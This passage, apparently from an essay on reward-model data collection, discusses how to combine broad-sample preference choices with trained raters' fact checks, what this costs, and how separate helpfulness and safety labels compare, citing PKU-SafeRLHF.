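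The developer still has to combine the two results. Suppose 65% of the broad sample prefers a charming answer to a plain one, a score difference of 0.62, but the trained raters find a false claim in the charming answer. If the developer subtracts 2 points for a false claim, the plain answer wins by 1.38. The size of that penalty is a value judgement that no panel can make. If people in the broad sample had already noticed the error and marked the answer down, the penalty would count the same fault twice.

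Alternatively, the developer could tell people in the broad sample about the false claim before they choose. They would then decide for themselves how much it matters, though some might just follow the experts. Telling only a random half of the sample would show how much the information changes people's choices.

The main drawback is cost. At 50 cents a choice, one label for each of 10,000 pairs costs $5,000. If a trained rater earns $30 an hour and takes ten minutes to check an answer, checking both answers in every pair would cost another $100,000. Checking a random tenth of the pairs would cost $10,000, and the developer could train a separate model on the results to predict errors in the rest. A broad sample also reduces coverage if many people judge each pair. Jiang and colleagues' 12,500 choices covered only 500 pairs.

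Scoring attributes separately can also miss how an answer works as a whole. Ares and Varela give the example of two espressos that a trained panel might score as equally bitter, while consumers find one too bitter because its foam feels different. Two answers may likewise get the same scores for accuracy and clarity even though one puts the important point first. The developer therefore can't replace the overall preference with a sum of attribute scores.

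PKU-SafeRLHF offers limited evidence on asking separate questions. It labels which answer is more helpful separately from which is safer, so a developer can see when the two conflict. In the comparison with the 21 principles, the safety labels went against the consensus in 14.0% of cases, almost the same as the general preference labels (14.4%), while the helpfulness labels did so in 20.0%. Asking only about safety therefore didn't bring annotators noticeably closer to the principles. But some of the principles concern helpfulness, so even a perfect safety label would sometimes contradict them.

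These labels also can't show whether different people should answer the two questions. To test that, a developer could build two datasets with equal budgets, one with ordinary preference labels and one that combines trained raters' accuracy checks with a broad sample's choices. The developer could then train a reward model on each and compare how well the models predict the choices of new people who know about any factual errors.
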